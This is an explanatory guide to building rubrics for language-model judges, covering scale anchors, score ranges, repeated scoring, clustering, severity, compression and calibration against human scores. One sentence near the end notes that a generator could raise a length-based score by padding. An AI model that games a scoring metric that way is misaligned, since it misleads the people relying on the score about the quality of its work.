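Writing five good anchors for every dimension takes time, and some of that work may be unnecessary. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested what happens when parts of a judge's instructions are missing. They had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, score responses from BiGGen-Bench from 1 to 5. This benchmark has nine kinds of task and handwritten criteria. By default, the judges saw these criteria and a reference answer worth a 5. Each judge scored every response five times, and the table shows how well the average correlated with human scores.

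| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria reduced both judges' performance more than removing the reference answer did, and removing either had a larger effect on the weaker judge. The "criteria" here include both a general statement of what to look for and descriptions of the five levels, so the fall from 0.666 to 0.591 overstates the contribution of the descriptions alone.

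Yamauchi and colleagues also tested judges with descriptions of only levels 1 and 5. The judges' scores correlated with human scores at least as well as when they saw all five descriptions, probably because a model can infer the middle levels from the two ends. The judges may also have needed the upper descriptions less than usual, since the reference answer was already an example of a 5.

Despite this result, middle anchors could still prevent some errors that correlation ignores. A judge that scores everything one point lower than people do still correlates with them perfectly. The offset doesn't affect how outputs rank, but it can change which ones pass a threshold. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. Its judge rated severity from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. The median failure rates,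 53% and 97% for the two kinds of misuse, therefore depend on where the judge draws the line between 2 and 3. On a scale like this, the descriptions of levels 2 and 3 deserve the most care.

The judges' consistency was a poor indicator of their accuracy. Without the criteria, GPT-4o agreed less with people but repeated its own scores just as reliably. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.908 across its five scores with the criteria and 0.909 without them.

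The closest tests with other judges vary the amount of detail instead of removing the middle levels. *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) had four models grade 12,100 essays by English learners using the original 375-word rubric, a 78-word version or no rubric. Both rubrics described all six levels, and the short one still used phrases such as "good organization". For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the long version improved agreement with experts by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric got longer. Agreement was only around 0.6, against the 0.8 to 0.9 typical between experts, so neither rubric made these models good enough to replace a human marker.

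Level descriptions have been tested less directly on newer judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated several hundred sentences for sentiment and several hundred for toxicity, using short, medium or long prompts. The long prompt described every level of the scale. It made no difference for sentiment, where the judges already agreed almost perfectly with people, but raised alpha from 0.910 to 0.941 for toxicity. The long prompt also added examples and a step-by-step procedure, so the gain can't be attributed to the level descriptions alone.

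Detail may help most where the judge would struggle without it. *Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that finer rubrics improved grading on one set of student answers and worsened it on another, and attributed the difference to how hard the questions were. A reasonable approach is to describe both ends of the scale first, test the judge on outputs that people have scored, and then describe the middle levels where the judge's scores are wrong or where a threshold falls.

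### The range and the number of levels

Judges don't always treat a score of 4 out of 5 as equivalent to 80 out of 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, covering tasks from similarity of meaning to the quality of summaries. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score. This version of the statistic is also lower when models are harsher or more lenient than people.

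| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small. It was outright best for only three of the six models, and it was best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

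The weaker results on the 0–10 scale seem to come partly from the human raters. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836, against 0.904 on 0–5), and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many levels a rubric should have.

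*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared many more ranges, but without human scores. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on thirteen scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The researchers converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100 and compared each with the score on the 0–5 scale. The two differed by more than 10 points, equivalent to half a point out of 5, in 14.2% of cases, and by more than 20 points in 5.7%.

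When the scale changed, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points on tasks that required judgement, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Some of this movement is ordinary inconsistency, because a judge may change its score even when the scale stays the same. Some comes from scales that few people would choose, such as 0.74 to 1.48, where 24% of scores moved. Switching to an ordinary 0–10 scale moved between 4.8% and 20% of scores, depending on the benchmark.

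When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, apparently treating the round number as the top. Those answers became 80 out of 100 after conversion. Adding an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of mathematics questions. On open-ended chat prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is more open to interpretation there. The instruction is a minimal top anchor, so this fits the finding that much of the benefit of anchors comes from describing the ends of the scale. However, the scoring prompts had no full rubric, and one with good anchors might prevent much of the movement.

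Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tested whether judges follow the descriptions or the numbers in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They reversed the numbering of the levels, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and kept the descriptions the same. A judge that follows the descriptions should give 1 where it previously gave 5. They also had each judge score everything twice with the normal numbering, to measure how much its scores varied without the reversal.

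On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 98% of the time with normal numbering but matched it only 81% of the time with the numbering reversed. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than two percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations. For most judges, it fell least when they checked whether a summary was consistent with its source and most when they judged coherence or relevance, which fits the advice to anchor scores to something checkable.

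A scale on which higher numbers are worse, like the one in PersistBench, may therefore cause avoidable errors. Judges may also misinterpret zero. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated toxicity from −3 to 3, they scored it too high by an average of 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than halfway to extremely toxic. When that scale was excluded, the choice of range shifted toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that explained the levels also reduced the error.

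The order the prompt lists the levels in can also affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges tended to favour levels in particular positions, which differed between models. Rotating the order over several runs reveals this bias. The effect may be small, since *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order or labels of the levels didn't fundamentally alter the distribution of scores, except for one small model.

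None of these results determines how many levels a scale should have. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) used a scale of 0, 1 and 2 because an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, had found that GPT-4's ten-point scores separated only about three groups of answers when compared with human scores. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) went further, arguing that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. Its evidence is that agreement between model judges and people rose from about 0.55 with three levels to about 0.73 with two.

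Most of that rise could come from having fewer categories to guess among. The measure, macro F1, averages how well the judge identifies each category, and random guessing among equally common categories would score about 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two. Merging levels also discards information. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) had an average error of 0.44 points, against 0.55 for the two seven-level scales. That difference probably overstates the benefit of finer scales, because the human scores were averages with fractions that a seven-level scale's whole numbers cannot match, and one of the seven-level scales was the troublesome −3 to 3.

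The anchors are a better guide than these averages to how many levels a scale needs. If the rubric's writer can describe three differences a judge could point to, the scale should have four levels. Starting with five is reasonable, but any two levels whose descriptions differ only by an adverb should be merged.

### Sample outputs as anchors

An anchor can also be a sample output with its score attached. Samples can show what is hard to describe, such as how original a design must be to deserve a 4. Rajasekaran used scored examples to calibrate Anthropic's judge of web pages. In a common form, used in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), the judge's prompt includes other responses to the same question, with human scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and instructions to use them as calibration anchors.

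Good samples should cover the range of quality and have scores that people agree on. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that raters largely agreed on and whose average score was close to a point on the scale. It also helps to vary features that shouldn't affect the score. If the only sample worth a 5 is also the longest, the judge may give longer answers higher scores. The samples must stay out of the set used to test the judge.

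The source of the sample's score also matters. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) had the judge itself score the sample once, then included that score in later prompts. This saves human effort and may make the judge's scores more consistent, but a judge that is too lenient will pass its leniency on to later scores.

Showing the judge human-scored samples in its prompt can work with fewer samples than correcting its scores afterwards. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared the two methods using the same human-rated items. Rescaling the judge's scores with a formula was unreliable with fewer than about 40 items, while putting the items in the prompt brought the judge's scores closer to the human ones.

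Samples can also make a judge look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five recent models mark 55 physics scripts of five short essays each. As samples, they added five more scripts to the prompt with their marks, taken from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks.

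| Marks out of 100 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Models with no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Models with the marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Models with the guidance and five samples | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The written guidance barely changed the marks, while the samples brought them close to the human average. Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 25.1 marks to 3.4. But the models' rankings still had almost no relation to the human ranking. The models had learned roughly what marks people give, but not which scripts deserved higher ones. A judge that gave every script 66 without reading it would probably also have had a low average error.

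However, the human marks were a weak test of ranking, because the average correlation between two human markers was only 0.054, which left hardly any shared ranking for the models to match. Samples might help more on a task where people agree. The experiment shows why a test of anchors should measure ranking as well as average error, and should first check whether people agree with one another.

Judges may also rely on a sample that is wrong. In the same paper, models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. The average of their marks had an error of 12.7% of the available marks with no reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one and 31.6% with a deliberately corrupted one. The corrupted solution increased the error because the models often took marks away from correct answers that didn't match it. All the answers came from older language models, which may make different mistakes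 from students, but the size of the increase is a good reason to check every sample before using it.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that changing the score given to a reference answer shifted the judges' scores substantially, far more than changing the order of the levels did. Earlier scores of the work under review can also interfere. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* gave judges a random low score, presented as if it came from a previous review of the answer, and concluded that such scores compromise the judge's independence. Someone who uses a rubric to guide revisions should therefore keep scores from earlier rounds out of the judge's prompt.

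### Averaging repeated scores

Even with good anchors, a judge may give the same output a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Averaging scores from several runs reduces this noise. Yamauchi and colleagues compared ways of combining five scores per response. They also tried a single score from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. The table gives each method's correlation with human scores.

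| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One score, greedy decoding | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The mean does best because it keeps information that the other methods discard. If a judge gives 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the most common score and the median are both 4, while the mean of 4.4 shows that the output is near the border between 4 and 5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) adds that the most common score represents the judge well only if its scores have a single peak. When the scores split between 2 and 5, the mean is also a poor summary, and it is worth finding the part of the anchor that the judge reads in two ways.

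Most of the benefit of repeated scoring comes from the first few runs. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that the stability of safety scores improved fastest between one run and five, and that an average of ten runs was stable to about one point in 100. For verdicts decided by majority vote, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single run matched the result of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about three runs, and 95% took eleven. The 15 least stable questions needed 15 runs to reach 90%, so it makes sense to use extra runs on outputs whose first few scores disagree.

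Averaging can't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. If the judge is off by $b$ points on average and its scores vary around that level with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the mean of $n$ independent scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Suppose a judge is too lenient by 0.5 points and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. The root-mean-square error is 0.78 points for one score and 0.57 for the average of five. Averaging more scores cannot bring it below the 0.5 points of leniency.

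Reducing $b$ requires scores that err in different directions. One way to get them is to score once with the normal numbering and once with the reversed numbering, convert the reversed score back to the original scale, and average the two. In Kim and colleagues' reversal experiment, this improved the correlation with human scores in 13 of 14 cases, but the comparison was with a single score, so some of the gain would have come from any second run. Averaging scores from different models addresses the problem more directly, since each model tends to score too high or too low in its own way. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, averaging three models cut the average deviation from human scores by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity.

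## Finding where scores cluster, round by round

Averaging makes a judge's scores steadier, but if the judge gives three quarters of the outputs a 3, even steady scores do little to show which output is better. Whoever writes the rubric should therefore check how the scores are distributed on each dimension, work out why they cluster where they do, and check again after every change to the rubric, the judge or the generator.

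### A pilot round

The outputs in the pilot set should differ about as much as real ones will, and preferably a little more. In the invented example of council meeting summaries, the set might hold twenty, with some from a strong model, some from a weak one, some by the town's own clerks, and a few good ones deliberately made worse. The author has added a "balance" dimension after noticing that some summaries gave only one side of an argument. Suppose the judge scores all twenty on every dimension, with the following results.

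| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Share at commonest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3.40 | 1.07 | 35% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 4.80 | 0.51 | 85% |
| Usefulness | 0 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.40 | 0.66 | 70% |
| Economy | 0 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 3.05 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Balance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 3.85 | 0.57 | 80% |

In these counts, Coverage looks well spread, but each of the other four dimensions has at least 70% of the summaries at one score. The mean alone would not reveal this clustering, since Economy's average of 3.05 is also about what an even spread from 1 to 5 would give. A dimension with so little spread has little effect on which summary gets the best total, whatever its weight.

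The next step is to read the outputs in each cluster along with the judge's explanations, which can reveal in minutes a fault that statistics would not identify. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges agreed reasonably well with experts on three qualities of news summaries (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.64), but their agreement on fluency was worse than chance (−0.42 and −0.11). The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset was in lower case. The paper suggests that this wording contributed, but it may not be the whole explanation, because untrained human raters also had an alpha below zero on fluency.

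The last check is against human scores. Two residents score ten or more summaries from across the judge's range, without seeing the judge's scores. For economy, the comparison might look like this, with the residents' scores averaged and rounded:

| Summary | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
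| Judge | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

When the residents score a summary one point higher, the judge scores it only 0.37 points higher on average, based on a regression of the judge's scores on the residents' scores. The judge is still excellent by the usual measures, because its mean is only 0.1 below the residents' mean and the correlation is 0.86.

How well a judge agrees with human raters depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined scores were reliable, so they were not rating at random, but they seem to have been rating something else. The residents in the example are a sensible panel because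 the summaries are for them.

### Four causes of a cluster

When many outputs get the same score on a dimension, there can be four causes, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Two people can usually identify the cause using about ten of these outputs. They separately rank the outputs on that dimension without the rubric, then score them with it.

| Cause | Order without the rubric | Scores with the rubric | Remedy |
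|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs really are alike | The two people's orders don't match | Nearly all the same | Keep the rubric and collect more varied outputs |
| The anchor is too broad | The orders match | Nearly all the same | Divide the level |
| The judge compresses, or is too lenient or severe | The orders match if the judge compresses | More spread out than the judge's, or all higher or lower | Correct the judge's scores or change the judge |
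| The dimension is saturated | The orders don't match | Full marks, deservedly | Keep the requirement as a check and add a harder one |

In the example, balance scores cluster at 4 because the summaries are alike. Only three of the twenty meetings involved any argument, so most summaries had no opposing views to represent. Rewriting the anchors to force a spread would only make the judge give different scores to summaries that are equally balanced. The pilot set needs more contentious meetings instead. If the summaries are still alike after that, the cluster reflects how the generator behaves, which may be useful to know.

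The level 2 anchor for usefulness is broad enough to cover both a summary that muddles one decision out of eight and one that muddles seven. The residents can easily tell which is better, but they have to give both a 2 if they follow the anchors. Changing "every" to "most" in levels 3 and 4, and rewording level 2 to match, lets the first summary score higher.

The residents' scores for economy range from 1 to 5 with the same anchors the judge had, so the problem is the judge. Better wording may help a little, but correcting the judge's scores or finding a judge that uses more of the scale is a more direct fix.

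Accuracy looks saturated, with 17 of the 20 summaries at full marks, but a judge that missed errors would give the same scores. The author can check by reversing the result of a vote in each of five of these 17 summaries and submitting them again. If all five lose marks, the judge can detect the fault and the original summaries deserved their 5s. Otherwise, the judge is too lenient and the dimension may not be saturated. To check a cluster in the middle of the scale, the author can have an expert improve a few of the outputs and see whether their scores rise.

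If people are scarce, the judge can order the outputs by comparing them in pairs, which often separates outputs that tie when scored alone. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment on essays by English learners in which Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.021 when it scored essays singly and 0.633 when it compared pairs. Quadratic weighted kappa is a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value near zero means the single scores were almost useless, even though the model could evidently tell better essays from worse.

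### Severity and leniency

Personnel and education researchers call a rater *severe* if their scores are systematically too low and *lenient* if they are too high. Models differ far more in severity than trained people do. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which preregistered its hypotheses and analyses, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school-leaving essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below the human reference and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above it, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve models' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation.

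The human reference came from websites that correct practice essays and has only one set of marks per essay, so it's a rough guide to where zero severity lies, but the 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on it.

Four sets of English essays allowed a firmer comparison because two trained people had marked each one. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most and least severe models differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven models with one pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but on a like-for-like measure, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as among the trained raters.

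With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite graded so severely that it failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though the reference would have passed them.

Leniency is also common. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges. On average, Llama 3 8B scored outputs 23.0 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points higher. Llama's average error in either direction was 27.7 points, so most of its error was leniency. The two judges agreed with each other more than either agreed with people.

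The direction of a judge's bias doesn't carry over from one model to another, even within a family. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. Twelve scored below the human raters and six above. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was almost unbiased, at −0.04, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most lenient, at +0.28.

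### Compression

In contrast, all 18 models compressed the scale. They gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% for the human raters. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 also compressed the scale, although its average bias was only −0.01. It scored weak essays too high and strong ones too low, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

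A similar pattern appears outside writing. In the Clock Drawing Test, a screening test for cognitive impairment, older people draw a clock showing ten past eleven and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 to 5. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave 597 drawings, about a hundred per score, to four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models tended to score 0s as 1s and 5s as 4s. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as an image model trained on such drawings, but its average error was larger (0.67 points against 0.52).

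The language models gave scores of 0 and 5 much less often than people did, while the trained image models gave them about as often. This is better evidence than the direction of the errors, because a wrong score for a drawing at either end of the scale can only be closer to the middle. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each level, did not remove the difference between the language models and people, and neither did taking the clinical vocabulary out of the prompt.

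Regression slopes measure compression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found slopes between 0.29 and 0.44 for five judges on 1,548 ratings of essays by English learners. Three of the judges were language models, and two were versions of a *decision model*, which returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. The human labels were at level 4 or 5 for 36% of the ratings, but no judge gave those levels to more than 4.2%.

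These judges also scored too low, usually by about one level. Adding one level to every score raised exact agreement for one of them from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% between human raters. But a constant shift barely changes the slope, so severity and compression need separate corrections. These faults are not universal, since a second decision model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, without any shift.

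Low slopes can overstate compression, because human scores contain errors too. An essay with the top human mark probably received it partly by luck, so a second reader would tend to score it a little lower, even without avoiding high marks. In the same study, the slope of one human rater's scores on the other's was only 0.50. The judges' slopes were measured against the average of two raters, which contains less error than one rater's score, so their compression is somewhat worse than a comparison with 0.50 suggests.

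Sunkavalli dealt with this problem by sorting the English essays by the first rater's score and comparing the models with the second rater, so that luck in the first score didn't affect the comparison. The Brazilian essays had no second rater, and on those the models had seemed to compress the scale, scoring the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. On the English essays, the stricter test confirmed compression in two of the four sets, but found none in the third and the opposite in the fourth, a set of long narratives.

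Judges can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared raw code recovered from compiled programs with versions that a model had tidied up. The judge ordered them much as one human rater did, but the gap in its scores was 2.8 times as large. The test had only 20 pairs and one human, so either the judge or the human could be wrong about the size of the gap. Even so, evaluators should check that a judge compresses differences on a given task before they stretch its scores.

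### Halo

A judge may also let its general impression of an output influence every score, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. In a pilot round, scores on different dimensions then rise and fall together even when the outputs have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, an accurate but long-winded summary might get a 4 for both accuracy and economy. Good outputs tend to be good in several ways, so a correlation between dimensions doesn't by itself prove a halo effect. To account for this, Sunkavalli removed the part of each score predicted by the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity, then measured the correlation among the remainders.

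When Sunkavalli had models score the same traits of the same English essays as trained human raters, the models showed less halo. Their median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The registered comparison had suggested that models had as much halo as trained people or more, but it compared models marking Brazilian essays with people marking English ones. Sunkavalli ran the check on the same essays only after seeing that result and regards the question as open.

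There is clearer evidence for the remedy, which is to score each dimension in a separate call. On 125 essays, this cut the median halo of six cheap models from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved.

### Breaking ties with probabilities

Liu and colleagues proposed an early response to clustering in *G-Eval* (2023). They noticed that a model asked for a score from 1 to 5 often gives most outputs the same whole number, which leaves many ties. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each digit, before it writes one. G-Eval uses those probabilities as weights:

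$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\, s.$$

Suppose the judge gives two summaries a 3 for economy. For the first, it assigned a probability of 0.40 to a 2, 0.55 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 4. For the second, the probabilities were 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. Weighting each score by its probability gives 2.65 and 3.30, which breaks the tie. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores and used each score's share of the sample as its probability. Taking the mean of repeated scores, which worked best for Yamauchi and colleagues, estimates the same weighted score.

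Weighting by probability changes the score little when a judge gives one score nearly all the probability. In a test from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Llama 3.3 70B did this with a score of 4, so the weighted score is also about 4.

Weighting also doesn't widen a compressed scale, and can narrow it. A judge that assigns 60% probability to a 5 and 40% to a 4 produces 4.6, because uncertainty at the end of a scale can only pull the average inwards. One of the decision models scored the English learners' essays both ways. Its slope was 0.37 when it chose the most likely level and 0.29 when it averaged the levels and rounded the result. The two versions differed in other small ways, but the lower slope is consistent with the arithmetic.

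### Calibrating scores to human ones

*Calibration* uses a set of outputs that people have scored to learn how to convert the judge's scores to the human scale. In the economy example, the best-fitting line for predicting the residents' score $h$ from the judge's score $x$ is

$$h = 2x - 3,$$

which turns the judge's 2s, 3s and 4s into 1s, 3s and 5s. That restores the ends of the scale. But all seven summaries that had a 3 still have a 3, although the residents gave them anything from 2 to 4. Calibration can move a cluster or stretch the space around it, but cannot separate outputs to which the judge gave identical scores.

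After the registered analyses, Sunkavalli tested calibration on essays not used to fit it. The errors below are root-mean-square values out of 1,000, averaged over the twelve models.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Add a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole human distribution | 100 | 178 |

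Using ten essays gave most of the gain, and going from 30 to 100 added almost nothing. But the remaining error was large, because the models and the human reference disagreed about individual essays. For Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600, adding a constant to its scores cut the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But it also wrongly passed 16%, so the judge still misjudged about a quarter of the essays.

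The last row of the table looks odd, since matching the human distribution removes severity and compression together. Sunkavalli puts the poor result down to overfitting. There is a simpler explanation. If the judge's scores correlate with human scores at $r$, and human scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the expected errors are

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} \ \text{ with the human spread}, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2} \ \text{ with the best-fitting line}.$$

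In the audit, $\sigma$ was about 180 and $r$ about 0.52, which gives 176 and 154, very close to the observed 178 and 154. A judge that often misjudges essays makes smaller errors on average if it stays near the middle, because a confident 900 for an essay that deserves 500 is such a large error, so some compression is reasonable. Whether to undo it depends on the use. The straight line is better for minimizing average error, while a user who needs the right number of outputs to reach the top and bottom levels should match the distribution and accept larger individual errors.

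Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, chose to match the distribution. Their system, RULERS, first has a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, so that the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes evidence, and the system checks that the quotations really occur in the text. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts then combines the results into a provisional score $z$. The final score is

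$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}\big(F_Z(z)\big),$$

rounded to a permitted level. $F_Z(z)$ is the share of calibration texts with a provisional score of $z$ or less, and $F_Y^{-1}$ gives the human score at the same position. If a new essay does better than 90% of the calibration essays, it gets the human score that sits at the 90th percentile.

On American school essays, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this raised weighted kappa from 0.458 for direct scoring to 0.708. Calibration accounts for only part of that rise. The same calibration raised the direct scores to 0.541, while RULERS without the distribution matching reached 0.657, so the checklist seems to provide better information to calibrate. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On summaries, calibrated direct scores reached 0.366 and RULERS 0.398, a difference about as large as the margin of error, and with only 100 human-scored texts the direct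 scores were ahead.

A judge that scores at random can be calibrated to match the distribution of human scores perfectly, so a matching distribution doesn't show that the judge agrees with humans on individual outputs. That agreement should be measured after calibration, on texts that weren't used to fit the calibration.

Rangel and Davalos also tried calibration, learning where each of the six human levels begins on a model's scale. It didn't help any individual model, because whole-number scores leave few places to put the boundaries. The best model's weighted kappa was 0.604 without calibration, 0.538 after calibration on 100 essays and 0.601 after calibration on 400. An average of three models has more distinct values, and it reached 0.621 after calibration on 100 essays. Calibrating essay length alone gave 0.688. Length and the three models together reached 0.758, about the same as the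 0.745 between human raters.

So word count did nearly as well on these essays as RULERS did on another sample from the same collection. Human scores there correlate strongly with length (0.73), presumably because better writers also write more in a school test. The formula may be fine for predicting marks, but it would be a poor guide for revision because a generator could raise its score by padding.

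The strongest models may need less correction. On the first 50 essays, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 without calibration, which is close to the agreement between people. With so few essays, the true figure could be between 0.59 and 0.85.

### Keeping rounds comparable

After the pilot round, the author revises the rubric and the generator produces new summaries. If the usefulness score then goes up, either change could be the reason. To separate them, the judge should score the original twenty summaries again with the revised rubric. Suppose the change from "every" to "most" has this effect:

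| Usefulness | Original anchors | Revised anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Original summaries, mean | 2.40 | 3.05 |
| Original summaries, share at commonest score | 70% | 40% |
| New summaries of the same meetings, mean | – | 3.40 |

The scores are less clustered, but the mean has also risen by 0.65 without any change to the summaries. The new summaries are therefore better by 3.40 − 3.05 = 0.35 points, not by the full point between the two rounds' averages. If the author looks only at the fixed set, the anchors will gradually fit those twenty summaries and nothing else. Including a few new outputs each round prevents this.

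A calibration fitted in one round may be wrong after the rubric is next revised. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing the five separate scores with one overall score moved the models' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed which models were the most severe, but rewording the English one changed the order considerably. While the rubric and judge stay the same, the calibration should too, because forcing every new batch into the original human distribution would give better outputs the same average as before.

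The judge itself can change between rounds. Sunkavalli compared the scores that older and newer models gave to the same Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain and had no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse. Calibrating each version separately on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline. Keeping the old judge is not always possible, because providers can withdraw a model, as happened with Sonnet 4 during Sunkavalli's study.

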